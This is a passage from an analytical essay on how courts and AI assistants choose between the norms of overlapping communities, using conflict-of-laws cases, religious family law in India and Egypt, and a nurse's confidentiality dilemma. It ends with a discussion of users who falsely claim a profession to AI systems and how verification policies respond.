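Suppose the nurse has a weight of 0.9 for her profession and 0.6 for her faith, which become 0.6 and 0.4 after the division. On a scale of how much she tells a patient's family without his consent, her profession's norm is 0 and her faith's is 1. If nothing else influences her, the two pulls balance at 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, where her penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The penalty would be 0.4 if she followed her profession completely and 0.6 if she followed her faith. With β at 1 and no global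 distance, the compromise has the highest utility, at about 0.79, compared with 0.67 for following her profession and 0.55 for following her faith.

That is a sensible result for norms that people can follow to a degree, such as how formally to write or how much religious language to use. But confidentiality is a yes-or-no norm, at least to a first approximation. Telling the brother 40% of the prognosis, perhaps by hinting that he should come soon, breaks the rule on consent and also fails to inform the family properly. If the penalty for breaking a norm is the group's full weight however small the departure, the ranking changes:

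| What the nurse tells the family without consent | Penalty by distance | Penalty if each norm is yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (0) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A hint (0.4) | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| The full prognosis (1) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The hint goes from the best option to the worst because it satisfies neither community. The same problem arises whenever two groups disagree and both have some weight, because the formula ranks a point between them above full compliance with either.

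Once the hint is excluded, the nurse follows the group with more weight. With more than two groups, she follows the answer with the greater total weight. So for two incompatible yes-or-no norms, counting every membership gives the same answer as counting only the dominant one. Both views also depend on weights that the appendix gives no method for measuring. If the nurse's faith had a weight of 1.0 instead of 0.6, she would tell the family everything.

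The formula measures how well the nurse fits in with her groups, so the patient's interests count only so far as one of those groups has a norm that protects them. Tomašev and colleagues did not design it to settle such cases, and they say they are not making ethical prescriptions. They leave the extension to overlapping memberships for future study, in particular whether such memberships protect a society from polarisation or make it harder for people to reach their full utility.

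### A reply that satisfies most of the norms

The AI assistant should separate the issues in the brother's message before weighing anything. The nurse's profession and the law govern whether he may learn the prognosis. Her faith is more relevant to the order in which people hear the news once the patient has agreed to share it. The forum can decide what she posts there, but it has less authority over a private message that gives no advice.

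Her two countries' laws differ on what a relative may learn, but they may still be compatible. If one law allows her to tell a brother and the other forbids it without consent, she can comply with both by waiting for consent. The laws would conflict only if one required her to tell him.

The assistant could then draft a private reply in which the nurse says that she cannot discuss the patient's condition without his agreement, and that she will ask him soon whether he would like his brother to know. If he agrees, she can make sure the family hears before any friends or colleagues do. This complies with the professional rule, respects the purpose of the forum's ban, and follows her faith as far as the patient's consent allows. The assistant should not suggest that she hint at his condition as a compromise between the norms.

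If the patient refuses to let his family be told the prognosis, no reply will satisfy what the nurse's faith expects. Berman's procedure would then have the assistant tell the nurse plainly which norm it has set aside and why. The reason is that telling the patient's brother cannot be undone, whereas the family can still be told later if the patient changes his mind.

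## The view that membership should not decide

A court might pick one of a person's memberships, let her choose, or count them all. Each approach assumes that a community has a better claim to apply its rule when the person the rule protects or binds is a member. Several American scholars reject that assumption even for states, where membership is simplest. If they are right, the number of communities a person belongs to hardly matters, because the court should look at other facts, such as where people acted or what they were doing.

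The assumption is fairly recent in American constitutional law. Spillenger (2015) traces it to U.S. Supreme Court decisions of the 1930s. By then, state borders mattered less to the economy, and states relied more on their rules to regulate it. The Court stopped trying to confine those rules to events inside the state, and a party's domicile became as important as where the events occurred.

### Whether a state may favour its own people

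Ely (1981), in *Choice of Law and the State's Interest in Protecting its Own*, objected on moral grounds that a state has no legitimate interest in seeing its own people win. Before answering this charge, Weintraub restates it in *A Defense of Interest Analysis in the Conflict of Laws* as the claim that interest analysis is a complicated way of saying that each state wants the benefits of its law only for its own citizens.

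Ely's reasoning depends partly on who can vote. Lawmakers answer to residents, so they risk little by burdening people from elsewhere. According to Roosevelt, Ely suggested that if outsiders could vote, they could protect themselves and would not need the constitutional clause that promises them equal treatment.

Roosevelt borrows an example from Douglas Laycock, another critic of interest analysis. Mary lives in Maryland and Del in Delaware. They have two similar accidents in the same state. Mary is driving in one and Del in the other, and each time the passenger is injured. Delaware bars passengers from suing drivers, and Maryland does not. Del sues Mary in Delaware, and she counterclaims. A court that wanted only to help Delaware's people would apply the bar to Mary's claim but not to Del's. Mary would pay Del and receive nothing, although each had done the same thing to the other.

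Roosevelt is a little unfair to Currie in thinking that interest analysis leads to exactly this result. On the strict test, neither state has an interest in Del's claim, and in such cases Currie fell back on forum law, which would bar Del's claim too. But then Mary gets equal treatment only because of a fallback that Currie adopted for convenience and that the analysis of interests does not require.

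### Who decides what a state is interested in

Ely assumed that states have such preferences and called them illegitimate, but Brilmayer (1980), in *Interest Analysis and the Myth of Legislative Intent*, doubted that states have them. Legislatures seldom think about how far a statute should reach beyond the state, so a judge who finds an interest is usually not reporting a decision lawmakers made. Brilmayer also found it implausible that a rational legislature would have wanted Currie's results if it had considered the matter, because they are so unpredictable and parochial. Legislatures that write rules for interstate cases usually don't follow Currie's approach.

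Brilmayer's *Legitimate Interests in Multistate Problems* draws further evidence from federal cases in which a passenger sued a driver from another state. If a bar on such suits existed only to protect local drivers and their insurers, it should not have covered a visiting driver. Yet in these cases, where all the events occurred in one state, the driver's home raised no choice-of-law question. Courts seem to read a residents-only limit into a statute only when the case has some other connection to another state. This is probably the most damaging evidence against Currie, since it shows how judges read these statutes when they aren't thinking about choice of law.

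When judges do look for interests, they sometimes invent them, and Weintraub gives two examples. In *Dym v. Gordon* (1965), New York's highest court used Colorado's bar on passengers' suits to defeat one New Yorker's claim against another. It reasoned that the bar was meant to save the driver's insurance money for people in the other car, a purpose nobody had previously attributed to the statute. In *Conklin v. Horner* (1968), Wisconsin's supreme court let an Illinois passenger sue an Illinois driver, partly to deter careless driving in Wisconsin. Weintraub doubts that any driver slows down on entering a state because passengers can sue there.

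Weintraub considers these misuses of a sound method. Once judges know a rule's purpose, they can ask where the consequences of ignoring the rule would fall. To guard against invented purposes in constitutional analysis, Brilmayer proposed counting a state's claimed purpose only if it also affects how the state decides domestic cases. The purpose claimed in *Dym* would probably fail this test.

Currie's third step, where the court identifies another state's interest, raises a harder problem. Brilmayer and Seidell (2019), in *Jurisdictional Realism*, point out that Oregon's judges have the authority to say what Oregon law means but not what California is concerned about. They may assign California an interest that its own courts would disclaim.

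### Rules that reach only locals

Roosevelt turned the moral objection into a constitutional one. The Privileges and Immunities Clause of the U.S. Constitution entitles citizens of one state to the privileges of citizens in the others. On Roosevelt's reading, a state that gives its own people a right must give outsiders the same right in the same circumstances, unless the right is not fundamental, such as an elk-hunting licence, or the state has a substantial reason, beyond a wish to benefit locals, to treat outsiders differently. Delaware would therefore have to apply its bar to both Mary and Del or to neither. Roosevelt concludes that the clause "destroys" the idea of interests centred on domicile.

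Roosevelt derives a consistency test from a second clause, which requires each state to give full faith and credit to the laws of the others. For example, Al, from Alabama, has one collision with George in Alabama and another with Lou in Louisiana. When Al sues George, Alabama has a local plaintiff, a defendant from elsewhere and a local accident. When Lou sues Al, Louisiana has the same connections. Any reason Alabama gives for applying its law to the first case is therefore also a reason for applying Louisiana law to the second. Alabama may decide which connections matter most, but it cannot apply its own law to both cases. A federal judge could enforce this by comparing Alabama's decisions with one another, without ranking the states' interests.

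The U.S. Supreme Court has not adopted this test. In *Allstate Insurance Co. v. Hague* (1981), it let Minnesota apply its own insurance law after a Wisconsin man died in a Wisconsin crash, so his widow could collect $45,000 instead of $15,000. Minnesota was connected to the case because he had worked there, the insurer did business there, and the widow had since moved there. Roosevelt considers the decision wrong because Minnesota would surely not have yielded to Wisconsin if the two states' positions had been reversed. Shreve, in *Choice of Law and the Forgiving Constitution*, observes that several constitutional clauses could easily be read as protecting outsiders, but the Court rarely uses them that way. Roosevelt's limits are therefore a proposal about what the Constitution requires, and states do not currently have to follow them.

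### In defence of looking after one's own

Currie answered that a legislature naturally acts for the people it governs. A Massachusetts rule that protected only Massachusetts wives did not insult wives in Maine, whose own legislature could protect them if it wished. Currie also did not think that a state's concern had to stop at its residents. He suggested, for example, that a state might want an injured visitor to recover damages so that she could pay her hospital bill there.

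Weinberg (1984), in *On Departing From Forum Law*, defended the point more aggressively, arguing that a state's power to legislate comes from its concern for its residents' welfare, and that critics who think it may govern events but not people misunderstand legislative power. Weinberg also called discrimination against nonresidents a "bugbear". A court that applies its own law against a nonresident treats her as it would a resident in the same position, and if it applies that law in her favour, she has no complaint. If it denies her the benefit of its law, it must be applying another state's, so it is not favouring its own.

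Weinberg thought the real inequality was among residents and arose when a court departed from forum law. Suppose Oregon's judges had applied California law to Kaufman, the spendthrift who borrowed in San Francisco. Oregon would then have protected the families of spendthrifts who borrowed in Oregon but not the families of those who borrowed in California. Weinberg thought it better to change a bad local rule for everyone. In *Pevoski v. Pevoski* (1976), a Massachusetts wife wanted to sue her husband over an accident in New York. New York allowed such suits, but Massachusetts had barred them at the time of the accident. Massachusetts's highest court applied its own later reform to her case instead of New York law, so later couples would benefit wherever their accidents happened.

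Weinberg's defence works for single rulings. Mary gets the treatment a Delaware passenger would get on her own claim, and she is subject to the law of her own state on Del's. But Roosevelt has the better argument here, because individual results can almost always be justified and the discrimination appears only when the rulings are compared.

But the Oregon families are a problem for anyone who would replace membership with place. Roosevelt cites Mark Gergen's distinction between two kinds of equality, treating people who act in the same state alike wherever they come from, and treating people from the same state alike wherever they act. When states' laws differ, no system can fully provide both. Gergen saw no clear reason to prefer either, but Roosevelt prefers the first because the Constitution seems to favor it.

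### Which objections reach a church or a guild

That constitutional reason does not apply to a church, a profession or an online forum, since the two clauses bind only states. These groups may still have a duty of equal treatment, depending on where that duty comes from. Laycock (1987), in *Equality and the Citizens of Sister States*, agrees with Brilmayer that states owe equal treatment to one another's citizens, but he bases the duty on the Constitution's text and the needs of a federal union. Brilmayer bases it on a broader political theory, which might extend beyond states. Even so, a church does nothing obviously wrong by keeping some benefits for members, since that is part of what membership means.

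The duty more plausibly falls on the forum. A court or an AI system that decides between a believer and an outsider owes something to both, whatever the church owes them. It can apply Roosevelt's consistency test even without a constitution. If it applies the believer's norm because he would benefit, it should be ready to apply the other person's norm when the positions are reversed. An outsider with no community has no norm to invoke in return, so in her case the test reveals the unfairness but does not correct it.

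Ely's point about voting is, if anything, stronger for communities other than states. Outsiders have no say in a guild's rules, and they often have no guild of their own to protect them. Currie could tell married women from Maine to rely on Maine for protection, but someone with no religion has no church to rely on.

Brilmayer's objection is weak when a community claims to bind its own members, but much stronger when an analyst infers that the community wants them to win. If a faith has no lawmaking body, a judge or an AI system making that inference has even more freedom to invent the faith's purposes, and even less authority to say what concerns it. Many communities, however, state whom they bind, so nobody has to infer it. A faith's dietary rules usually apply to believers wherever they eat, and a nursing code specifies the people it covers.

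### Place, activity and venue

The obvious replacement for membership is the place of the act. Roosevelt expects that states under his constitutional limits would rely heavily on territorial factors, though without Beale's rigid search for the last event. Weintraub agrees that anyone inventing choice of law from scratch would begin with place, but thinks the idea soon fails. If an injury is accidental and the place where it happens has no other connection with the parties, applying that place's limit on damages never serves the limit's purpose. Ontario was such a place for Babcock and Jackson.

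Roosevelt accepts part of this. After two Californians collide in Arizona, California law might reasonably decide whether a claim survives the driver's death, while Arizona law sets the speed limit. This is close to the distinction between loss-allocating and conduct-regulating rules. Roosevelt expects that Arizona may defer to the parties' shared home on only a few issues, but membership still counts on those.

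Another option is to look at what the parties were doing together. Laycock would apply the law of the place where their relationship is located. Roosevelt finds it odd that the rights of two Californians in Texas would then depend on whether they already knew each other. The idea suits professions better, since a confidentiality rule could apply to all those who nurse a patient, whether or not they belong to a council of nurses.

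A third possibility is the venue whose rules both sides could foresee. An international convention on product liability that took effect in 1977 uses a similar test. It lets a manufacturer avoid the law of the place of injury, or of the victim's home, by proving that it could not reasonably have foreseen its products reaching that place through commercial channels. Online, the equivalent might be the posted rules of a site that both people use. For strangers, these rules have a clear advantage over membership, because a newcomer can read them before she joins but cannot easily find out the religion of everyone she will meet there.

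The will in Thrace shows a possible drawback of applying the law of the place. If the Greek civil code had governed all property in Greece, Chatitze Molla Sali would have received her husband's entire estate there, but no Muslim in Thrace could have chosen Islamic law for such property. Rules based on place favour whoever makes the law there, which is rarely a minority. This is one reason minorities may value personal law, which follows them because of who they are.

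### Norms that belong to a setting

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) is the closest counterpart in AI research. Leibo and colleagues argue that people who disagree manage to live together because societies rely on shared ways of preventing and resolving conflict, including a common sense of what is appropriate. They contrast this with the usual idea of alignment, in which an AI system obeys one person's intentions or everyone is supposed to share some deep objective. They argue that people can live together without sharing objectives, and that trying to align them may mean one group imposes its values on others.

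The theory builds up the idea of a norm in steps:

- A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent.
- A sanction is anything said or done that conveys approval or disapproval.
- A norm exists when a convention of sanctioning, shared across a large group of strangers, encourages some behaviour or discourages its opposite.

Some norms are explicit, like laws and proverbs. Others are implicit, like how close to stand to someone in conversation, which people can judge but not state precisely. Among friends and relatives, what is appropriate depends more on their shared history.

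Norms vary with setting and role, and this is what matters when choosing between them. A comedy-writing assistant should behave differently from a customer-service representative, and a chatbot in a game for adults should behave differently from one in a game for everybody. Leibo and colleagues compare an AI system to the moderator of an online community, except that the AI moderates its own content. A moderator can usually judge what suits a technical support forum or a comedy forum without knowing who the users are elsewhere in their lives.

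This theory still relies on communities. A norm depends on a group whose approval and disapproval count, and Leibo and colleagues describe appropriateness as dependent on culture as well as role. They replace the speaker's own communities with the community that hosts the conversation. When several groups share a setting, someone must still decide which group's disapproval counts. Simon Osindero, who helped develop the theory, later returned to membership in the 2026 model with Tomašev and Franklin. The model's appendix gives each person a weight for every sub-culture.

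### When the settings overlap

Letting context decide which community's norms apply reduces clashes only if contexts overlap less than memberships do. If each of two communities' norms has an independent 80% chance of covering a given conversation, they compete in 64% of conversations, the same rate as for memberships that overlap to the same degree.

When only one community's norms cover a conversation, they apply to both people in it. One improvement is that an outsider no longer loses merely because the other person is a member, though she may still dislike the rule.

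Physical settings overlap fairly little, since a nurse working on a ward is not at worship at the same time. Online settings overlap much more. A private message may pass through a patient forum, concern a hospital, arrive on a phone at home and involve servers in another country. This overlap made the disputes over barcelona.com and Yahoo's auctions hard.

Someone also has to label the context, and the label can decide the case. Courts had the same trouble under the old rules that chose the law by place. Weintraub describes how judges who disliked a result would relabel a tort as a matter of contract, family law or procedure so that a different place's law applied. States also disagreed about whether a contract was made where the acceptance was sent or where it arrived. An AI system could likewise call the same message a medical disclosure, a family conversation or a forum post. Unless it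 picks the label for reasons independent of the result, labeling only moves the choice between norms to an earlier step.

Foreseeability can be such a reason. If a norm would surprise one of the people it affects, that counts against applying it to her. This does not always leave a single norm, but it excludes some that membership would include.

### What the nurse's assistant would ask

The brother's message came through the patient forum and concerns a patient the nurse is treating, so at least two contexts apply. He wants to know something she learned as a nurse. The patient could expect her to keep it confidential, and the brother can hardly be surprised that a nurse asks for consent first. The forum's ban on medical advice also applies to her reply, but she can reply without giving any.

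Her faith does not count, because the brother doesn't share it and could not have foreseen it, and neither the ward nor the forum is a religious setting. So this assistant, unlike one that counts every membership, would not suggest that she arrange for the family to hear the news first. The patient can ask for that himself. Her two nationalities do not count either, because the law of the place where she treats the patient governs what a relative may learn. This is true whether the ward is in one of her two countries or in a third.

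The assistant would again draft a private reply that waits for the patient's consent. To write it, the assistant needs to know how she got the information, where she works and where the message will appear, but not her religion or which passports she holds.

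## When people change membership to change the rule

Currie's method takes a party's home as given, but people have a reason to change their membership if it determines which rule applies. A husband can convert, a widow can move to another state, and a user can tell an AI assistant that she is a nurse.

People disagree about what effect changing membership to change the rule should have. One view is that a community has an interest only in its current members, so its interest in a person begins when she joins and ends when she leaves, whatever her reasons. The opposite view is that joining for the sake of a rule gives the new community no interest, and the community she left keeps the interest it had. Courts have adopted both views, and several in between.

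### When a change pays

Suppose the better rule is worth G to a person, changing membership costs her C, and the forum accepts the change with probability q. If she cares only about the rule, she expects to gain by changing when q × G is greater than C. For example, if the rule is worth $30,000 and the forum has a 50% chance of accepting the change, she expects to gain if changing costs less than $15,000.

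Some memberships are much harder to change than others. Moving to another state means finding a new home and perhaps a new job. Converting to another religion can mean losing one's family. In Egypt, security services summon people who want to move between Islam and Christianity and ask them to explain themselves, according to New Lines' *Egypt's Family Law Reforms Expose the Limits of Sectarian Citizenship* (2026). Typing "I am a nurse" to an AI system takes almost no effort, so even a small chance of a better answer makes it worthwhile.

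The burdens of membership also help to separate sincere converts from insincere ones. Someone who believes in her new faith would join even without the better rule, so the ordinary burdens of belonging hardly deter her. A requirement is useful if it is harder on people who want only the rule than on people who want to belong, but a fee or a delay is about equally hard on both.

### Moving after an accident

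In November 1959 Joseph Purcell, a Californian on his way to a holiday in Illinois, collided in Missouri with a car driven by Mrs Reich, who lived in Ohio. The crash killed her and one of her sons and injured the other. The three had been travelling to California, where the family was thinking of settling. Her husband, Lee Reich, later moved there with the surviving boy and sued. Missouri capped damages for a wrongful death at $25,000, while Ohio and California had no cap. The parties agreed that the damages for Mrs Reich's death would be $55,000 without the cap.

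In *Reich v. Purcell* (1967), the California Supreme Court refused to count the family's move after the accident. Chief Justice Traynor held that only their home at the time of the accident mattered, because otherwise "forum shopping would be encouraged". He could set this rule without disadvantaging anyone, because Missouri's cap protected Missouri defendants and Purcell was not one. The court therefore applied Ohio law, and Reich recovered the full amount.

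In *Allstate Insurance Co. v. Hague*, Lavinia Hague collected $45,000 instead of $15,000 because Minnesota law let her add together the cover her husband had bought on each of three cars. She had moved to Minnesota after his death and before she sued. Four of the eight Justices who decided the case thought her new residence was relevant but not enough by itself to justify applying Minnesota law, and the other four gave it no weight. The four who counted it also observed that nothing suggested she had moved to improve her claim.

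Most of the scholars who discussed the case in a symposium thought Minnesota had been wrong to apply its own law. One of them, Linda Silberman, proposed that one side should not be able to change the applicable law by acting alone. Weinberg (1982), in *Conflicts Cases and the Problem of Relevant Time*, defended the widow, Lavinia Hague, arguing that a state's power to look after its residents cannot be weaker for recent arrivals. Hague had to obey Minnesota's laws like everyone else there, and by the time of the trial no other state was responsible for her welfare. The U.S. Supreme Court had also just held, in a case about payments from Alaska's oil revenues, that a state may not discriminate against its newer residents.

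Weinberg is persuasive that Minnesota had an interest, but Silberman's worry is about Allstate, which had no say in where the widow lived. Weinberg's best answer is that the husband had paid for three coverages, so Minnesota's rule made Allstate pay out on insurance it had already sold. A move that imposed a new obligation on the other side would be harder to defend.

### A birth away from the reservation

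People can also try to keep a community from acquiring an interest. In December 1985, twins were born in Gulfport, Mississippi, about 200 miles from the reservation of the Mississippi Band of Choctaw Indians. Both parents belonged to the tribe and lived on the reservation. Within two weeks they had consented to the twins' adoption, and by the end of January a state court had given the babies to Orrey and Vivian Holyfield, who were not Native Americans. Under a 1978 federal statute, only the tribe's court could decide such a case if the children lived or were domiciled on the reservation.

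In *Mississippi Band of Choctaw Indians v. Holyfield* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the twins' domicile was the reservation. The Mississippi Supreme Court had thought the tribe had no claim, because the twins had never been there and their parents had made an effort to have them born elsewhere. But babies cannot choose a home, so the law gives the children of unmarried parents their mother's domicile, which was the reservation. Justice Brennan added that Congress had not meant to let individual members defeat the tribe's jurisdiction, since it also wanted to protect tribes from losing their children. Three dissenters would have respected the parents' deliberate decision to use the state court.

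The Choctaw parents wanted to remain members of the tribe but avoid one of its rules, which is a weaker position than giving up membership altogether. The case also differs from *Molla Sali*, where European judges upheld a man's right not to follow his minority's rules. His will disposed of his own property, whereas the Choctaw parents were deciding which community their children would grow up in.

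A community's right to decide does not settle what it will decide. The tribal court later let Vivian Holyfield adopt the twins.

### A conversion and a second wife

In India, family law depends on religion. Hindu law allows a man one wife, and Muslim law allows up to four. Meena Mathur married Jitender Mathur in 1978. In 1988 she learned that he had married Sunita Narula after both had converted to Islam. Her petition was one of several that the Supreme Court of India decided together in *Sarla Mudgal v. Union of India* (1995).

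The judges held that converting did not end a marriage made under Hindu law. Under the Hindu Marriage Act, a spouse's conversion gives the other spouse a ground for divorce, but it does not free the convert to remarry. The second marriage was therefore void, and the husband could face prosecution for bigamy. The judges did not need to find out whether he believed in Islam. Even if he was a Muslim in every other respect, his first wife had married under a rule of monogamy that he could not remove on his own.

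Sunita Narula had also petitioned the court. She said that Mathur's first wife had pressured him to return to Hinduism, and that he had agreed to support only that wife and their children. Narula remained a Muslim, and neither community's family law protected her. A second change of membership can hurt someone who relied on the first.

### Changing church in Egypt

Egypt is the fullest example because one spouse's change of denomination can replace the law that governs both. According to ‘Arafa's *Egyptian Interreligious Law*, the courts apply a Christian community's own rules on marriage and divorce only if husband and wife share a rite (the broad branch, such as Orthodox or Catholic) and a sect (the particular church, such as the Coptic or the Syriac). Otherwise they apply Islamic law, which also limits the Christian rules through the doctrine that no rule may violate public policy.

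In Egypt, if two spouses are Coptic Orthodox and the wife joins the Syriac Orthodox Church, they no longer share a sect, so Islamic law governs their divorce even though neither is a Muslim. Article 7 of the country's 1955 law on conflicts between religious laws disregarded a change of denomination made during a case, unless the person became a Muslim. Spouses could still change denomination shortly before they sued.

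Coptic Orthodox Christians in Egypt had more reason to change membership after June 2008, when their Church's regulations were rewritten to allow divorce only for adultery or change of religion. The 1938 regulations had allowed it on nine grounds, including physical abuse, though later Church leaders interpreted marriage much more strictly. Civil courts went on granting divorces that the Church did not recognise, so it considered thousands of divorced couples still married. The regulations were rewritten after Egypt's highest administrative court ordered Pope Shenouda III to let a divorced Copt remarry. *Divorce and Remarriage of Orthodox Copts in Egypt* (2011) warned that more Copts might convert to escape the new rules.

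*Diminished Capacity* (Ibrahim, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights, a human rights group, reports that many Christians changed denomination to change the rule that applied to them. Some of the changes were purely nominal. Women in particular wanted access to khul‘, a form of divorce in Islamic law for which a wife need not prove that her husband did anything wrong. She has to declare that she detests living with him, give up her financial claims and return the dower he paid her. The court must attempt a reconciliation first, and nobody can appeal its judgment.

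Radwan (October 19, 2026), in *Khul‘ Ruling between Christian Spouses over Mistreatment*, reported a 2023 case in the family court of Sharabiya, a district of Cairo. An Orthodox wife said that her husband habitually beat and insulted her. After she moved to the Syriac Orthodox Church, the court applied Islamic law and granted her khul‘. Under the Coptic Church's 2008 rules, beatings alone would not have ended a marriage.

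#### What the pending law would change

A bill now before Egypt's parliament would close this route. Under Article 21, a spouse's change of denomination during the marriage would not affect a dispute between the couple, and the court would apply the rules of the denomination under which they married. Ibrahim and colleagues, who worked from a leaked copy, and Al Manassa's *The unholy ghost of civil marriage* (2026) both describe the article this way. The article would cover maintenance and custody as well as divorce.

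The bill also adds some ways to end a marriage. Orthodox and Evangelical couples could end their marriage after three continuous years of separation if life together had become impossible. A Coptic Orthodox spouse would not have to wait if the other spouse had endangered her life. Catholics would still be unable to divorce. Churches could still refuse permission to remarry.

Under these rules the woman in Sharabiya could not have used khul‘. To end the marriage, she would have had to live apart from her husband for three years, unless the beatings endangered her life or she could prove adultery or one of the few other grounds. The bill does not settle who stays in the family home during that time.

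Ibrahim and colleagues accept that it could be good to hold couples to the law they married under, because both spouses knew that law at the time. They object that the bill does this while leaving too few grounds for divorce, and they expect some people to change religion instead. Article 21 mentions only a change of denomination, so it is unclear which law would apply if a spouse became a Muslim. New Lines reports that some Christian women already convert to end their marriages, since Egyptian law does not let a Muslim woman stay married to a non-Muslim. The bill would penalize conversion by barring Copts and Evangelicals who change religion from marrying anyone new in their church, even after returning to it, though they could remarry the spouse they had left.

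The Cabinet approved the bill on April 22, 2026, and the Speaker sent it to a joint committee on May 4 (Al Manassa, *Parliament refers family law bills to joint committee*, 2026). The parliamentary session ended without a debate. In September, a member of the legislative committee denied rumours of a withdrawal and said the committee had not yet begun to discuss the personal status legislation (Veto, *MPs Reveal the Fate of the Personal Status Law*, 2026). The Christian bill was still a draft in mid-November, when critics discussed it at a round table (Nagwa Ibrahim, *Will the Christian Personal Status Law End Family Crises?*, 2026). The old rule therefore still applies, and the bill would govern only cases filed after it takes effect.

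### Four remedies

Courts and lawmakers have tried four ways of dealing with changes like these, and each alters a different part of the calculation.

| Remedy | Effect on the incentive | Treatment of a sincere convert |
|---|---|---|
| Fix membership at the time of the event | A later change gains nothing | Her change counts for later events only |
| Refuse changes made for the rule | The forum is less likely to accept an insincere change | Her change counts if the court believes her |
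| Require proof or a waiting period | The change costs more | Her change counts after some trouble or delay |
| Let the change bind only the person who makes it | She gains nothing at another person's expense | Her change counts for her own affairs |

#### Fixing the time

Traynor's rule in *Reich* is easy to apply because an accident happens at a particular moment, and nobody has to ask why the family moved. A sincere newcomer loses little, since the old law governs only that one past event and everything afterwards falls under the new law.

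If the relevant event is the wedding, as in Article 21, a woman who marries and then sincerely changes church at thirty is still subject to her old church's divorce rules at seventy. The argument for this is that her husband may have relied on those rules. This argument is much weaker if both spouses changed church together, because then neither is taking anything from the other.

Fixing the time also encourages people to plan earlier. The Choctaw parents arranged the birth before any court was involved. Under the Egyptian bill, the grounds for divorce would differ by denomination and for some would include desertion and incompatibility of temperament, as Fakhry (2026) explains in *Not Just Divorce*. A couple could therefore have reason to choose their church before the wedding with a possible divorce in mind. That is less troubling than one spouse switching churches during a quarrel, because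 both spouses take part in the choice.

#### Refusing changes made for the rule

French lawyers call the second remedy *fraude à la loi* (evasion of the law). The leading case concerned the Princess de Bauffremont, a Belgian who had become French by marrying a French officer. A French court granted the couple a legal separation in 1874, but France did not then allow divorce. She moved to the German duchy of Saxe-Altenburg and became a citizen there in 1875. Its law treated a separated Catholic as divorced, and she soon married a Romanian prince in Berlin. Her first husband challenged this in France, and in 1878 the Court of Cassation held that she could not rely on her new nationality against him because she had acquired it only to escape French law.

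In principle, this approach lets a sincere convert who later needs a divorce rely on her new church's rules. But she has to persuade a judge that her conversion was sincere, and people often have several motives at once. A beaten wife may find the Syriac Church kinder than her own and also know that joining it would help her in court. The law of domicile avoids such inquiries by disregarding motive.

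Changing membership to come under a different rule is not necessarily wrongful. The woman in Sharabiya had a good reason to want a different law. A court that calls her change a fraud has to assume that the law she escaped should have continued to bind her. France restored divorce in 1884, six years after it refused to recognise the princess's divorce.

#### Proof and waiting periods

A forum can require evidence of membership or make newcomers wait, without examining their motives. In *Sosna v. Iowa* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Iowa rule that generally required a person to live in the state for a year before seeking a divorce from a spouse who lived elsewhere. Carol Sosna had filed about a month after arriving from New York. The Court reasoned that the rule only delayed her divorce, and that Iowa could reasonably avoid interfering in marriages in which another state had a greater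 interest.

A year's wait deters people who want only a quick divorce and doesn't burden settled residents. But a sincere newcomer must wait just as long, and she may need the divorce urgently. Proof is easier for honest people to provide if they already have it, as a registered nurse does. Proof is less useful for religious membership. A certificate shows that a church has admitted someone, but churches also admit many nominal converts. The church that issues it may be glad of new members and have little reason to look closely. The consent rules of Samet and Schmeidler require a claimant to have a certain number of supporters, which also tests whether others accept her rather than why she joined.

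#### Binding only the person who changes

*Sarla Mudgal* comes close to the fourth remedy. Mathur could become a Muslim, but his conversion could not take away his first wife's protection. No judge had to decide whether his faith was sincere, and a sincere convert could still have followed his new religion in everything except taking a second wife. The widow in *Hague*, by contrast, would probably have lost under this remedy, because her move increased what Allstate had to pay.

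Applying a change of membership only to the person who changes works less well where two people share a legal status. If a wife's change of church ended the marriage for her alone, her husband would still be legally married to her. A court has to choose, and it can do so only by asking what each spouse is entitled to. Mathur's first wife wanted to stop her husband from taking another wife without divorcing her. A husband who opposes a khul‘ wants to keep his wife in a marriage she detests, which is more a claim over her person than a protection of his own. Khul‘ also limits what he loses, since she gives up her financial claims and repays the dower.

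Even so, this seems the best starting point of the four. It depends on how a change affects other people, which a forum can usually find out, and it lets sincere converts live by their new rules without proving their sincerity. Fixing the time is a sensible addition for single events such as accidents. Neither remedy is fair if it closes the only tolerable way out of a marriage. In that case, divorce law needs changing more than the law about converts does.

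### A claim that costs nothing

A person who tells an AI system her profession is reporting a membership, not changing one, and the system usually cannot check it. The danger is therefore more that she will claim a profession falsely than that she will change professions to get a more favorable rule.

How strongly a claim of membership counts as evidence depends on what people gain by making it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people asking a medical question, 50 are nurses. If all the nurses mention their profession and one in ten of the others falsely claims it, there are 145 claims, of which 34% are true. If people then learn that nurses get fuller answers, and half of the others make the claim, there are 525 claims, of which fewer than 10% are true. A system that relies heavily on a claim anyone can make gives people a reason to make it falsely.

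The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models treats claims of membership as evidence of limited weight. Since Claude typically cannot verify who is writing, the document suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be best for the whole group. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine to answer even if most senders have bad intentions, because little harm could follow. If a user asks about the maximum dose of a medicine, for example, Claude may allow more latitude if it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, while remembering that people sometimes pose as doctors. Claude should also be more careful about requests to relax its behaviour than about requests to be more cautious.

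OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, addressed part of the problem through roles. In the 2025 versions, which OpenAI has since reorganised, an instruction's authority depended on whether it came from OpenAI, an application's developer or a user. A user who claimed to be the developer still had only a user's authority. This approach deals with claims to a higher role, but it helps less when a user claims to be a nurse, because being a nurse would not change her role in the conversation.

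Some companies verify users outside the conversation. Since 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to confirm their identity with a government document before using some of its models through its API. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified security professionals fuller help with defensive work. OpenEvidence, a medical search assistant, checks that American users are clinicians before giving them full access. Requiring an identity document may deter misuse because the company can trace the user, but the document does not show that she belongs to a profession. A professional register can establish this if the company also confirms that the entry belongs to the person typing.

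Requiring proof can also exclude honest users. Suppose a register check in the example above lets through 45 of the 50 nurses and five of the other people. Then 90% of those who pass are nurses, but five nurses don't get the fuller answer, perhaps because they trained abroad or have a new surname. In countries without a searchable register, no nurses would get it.

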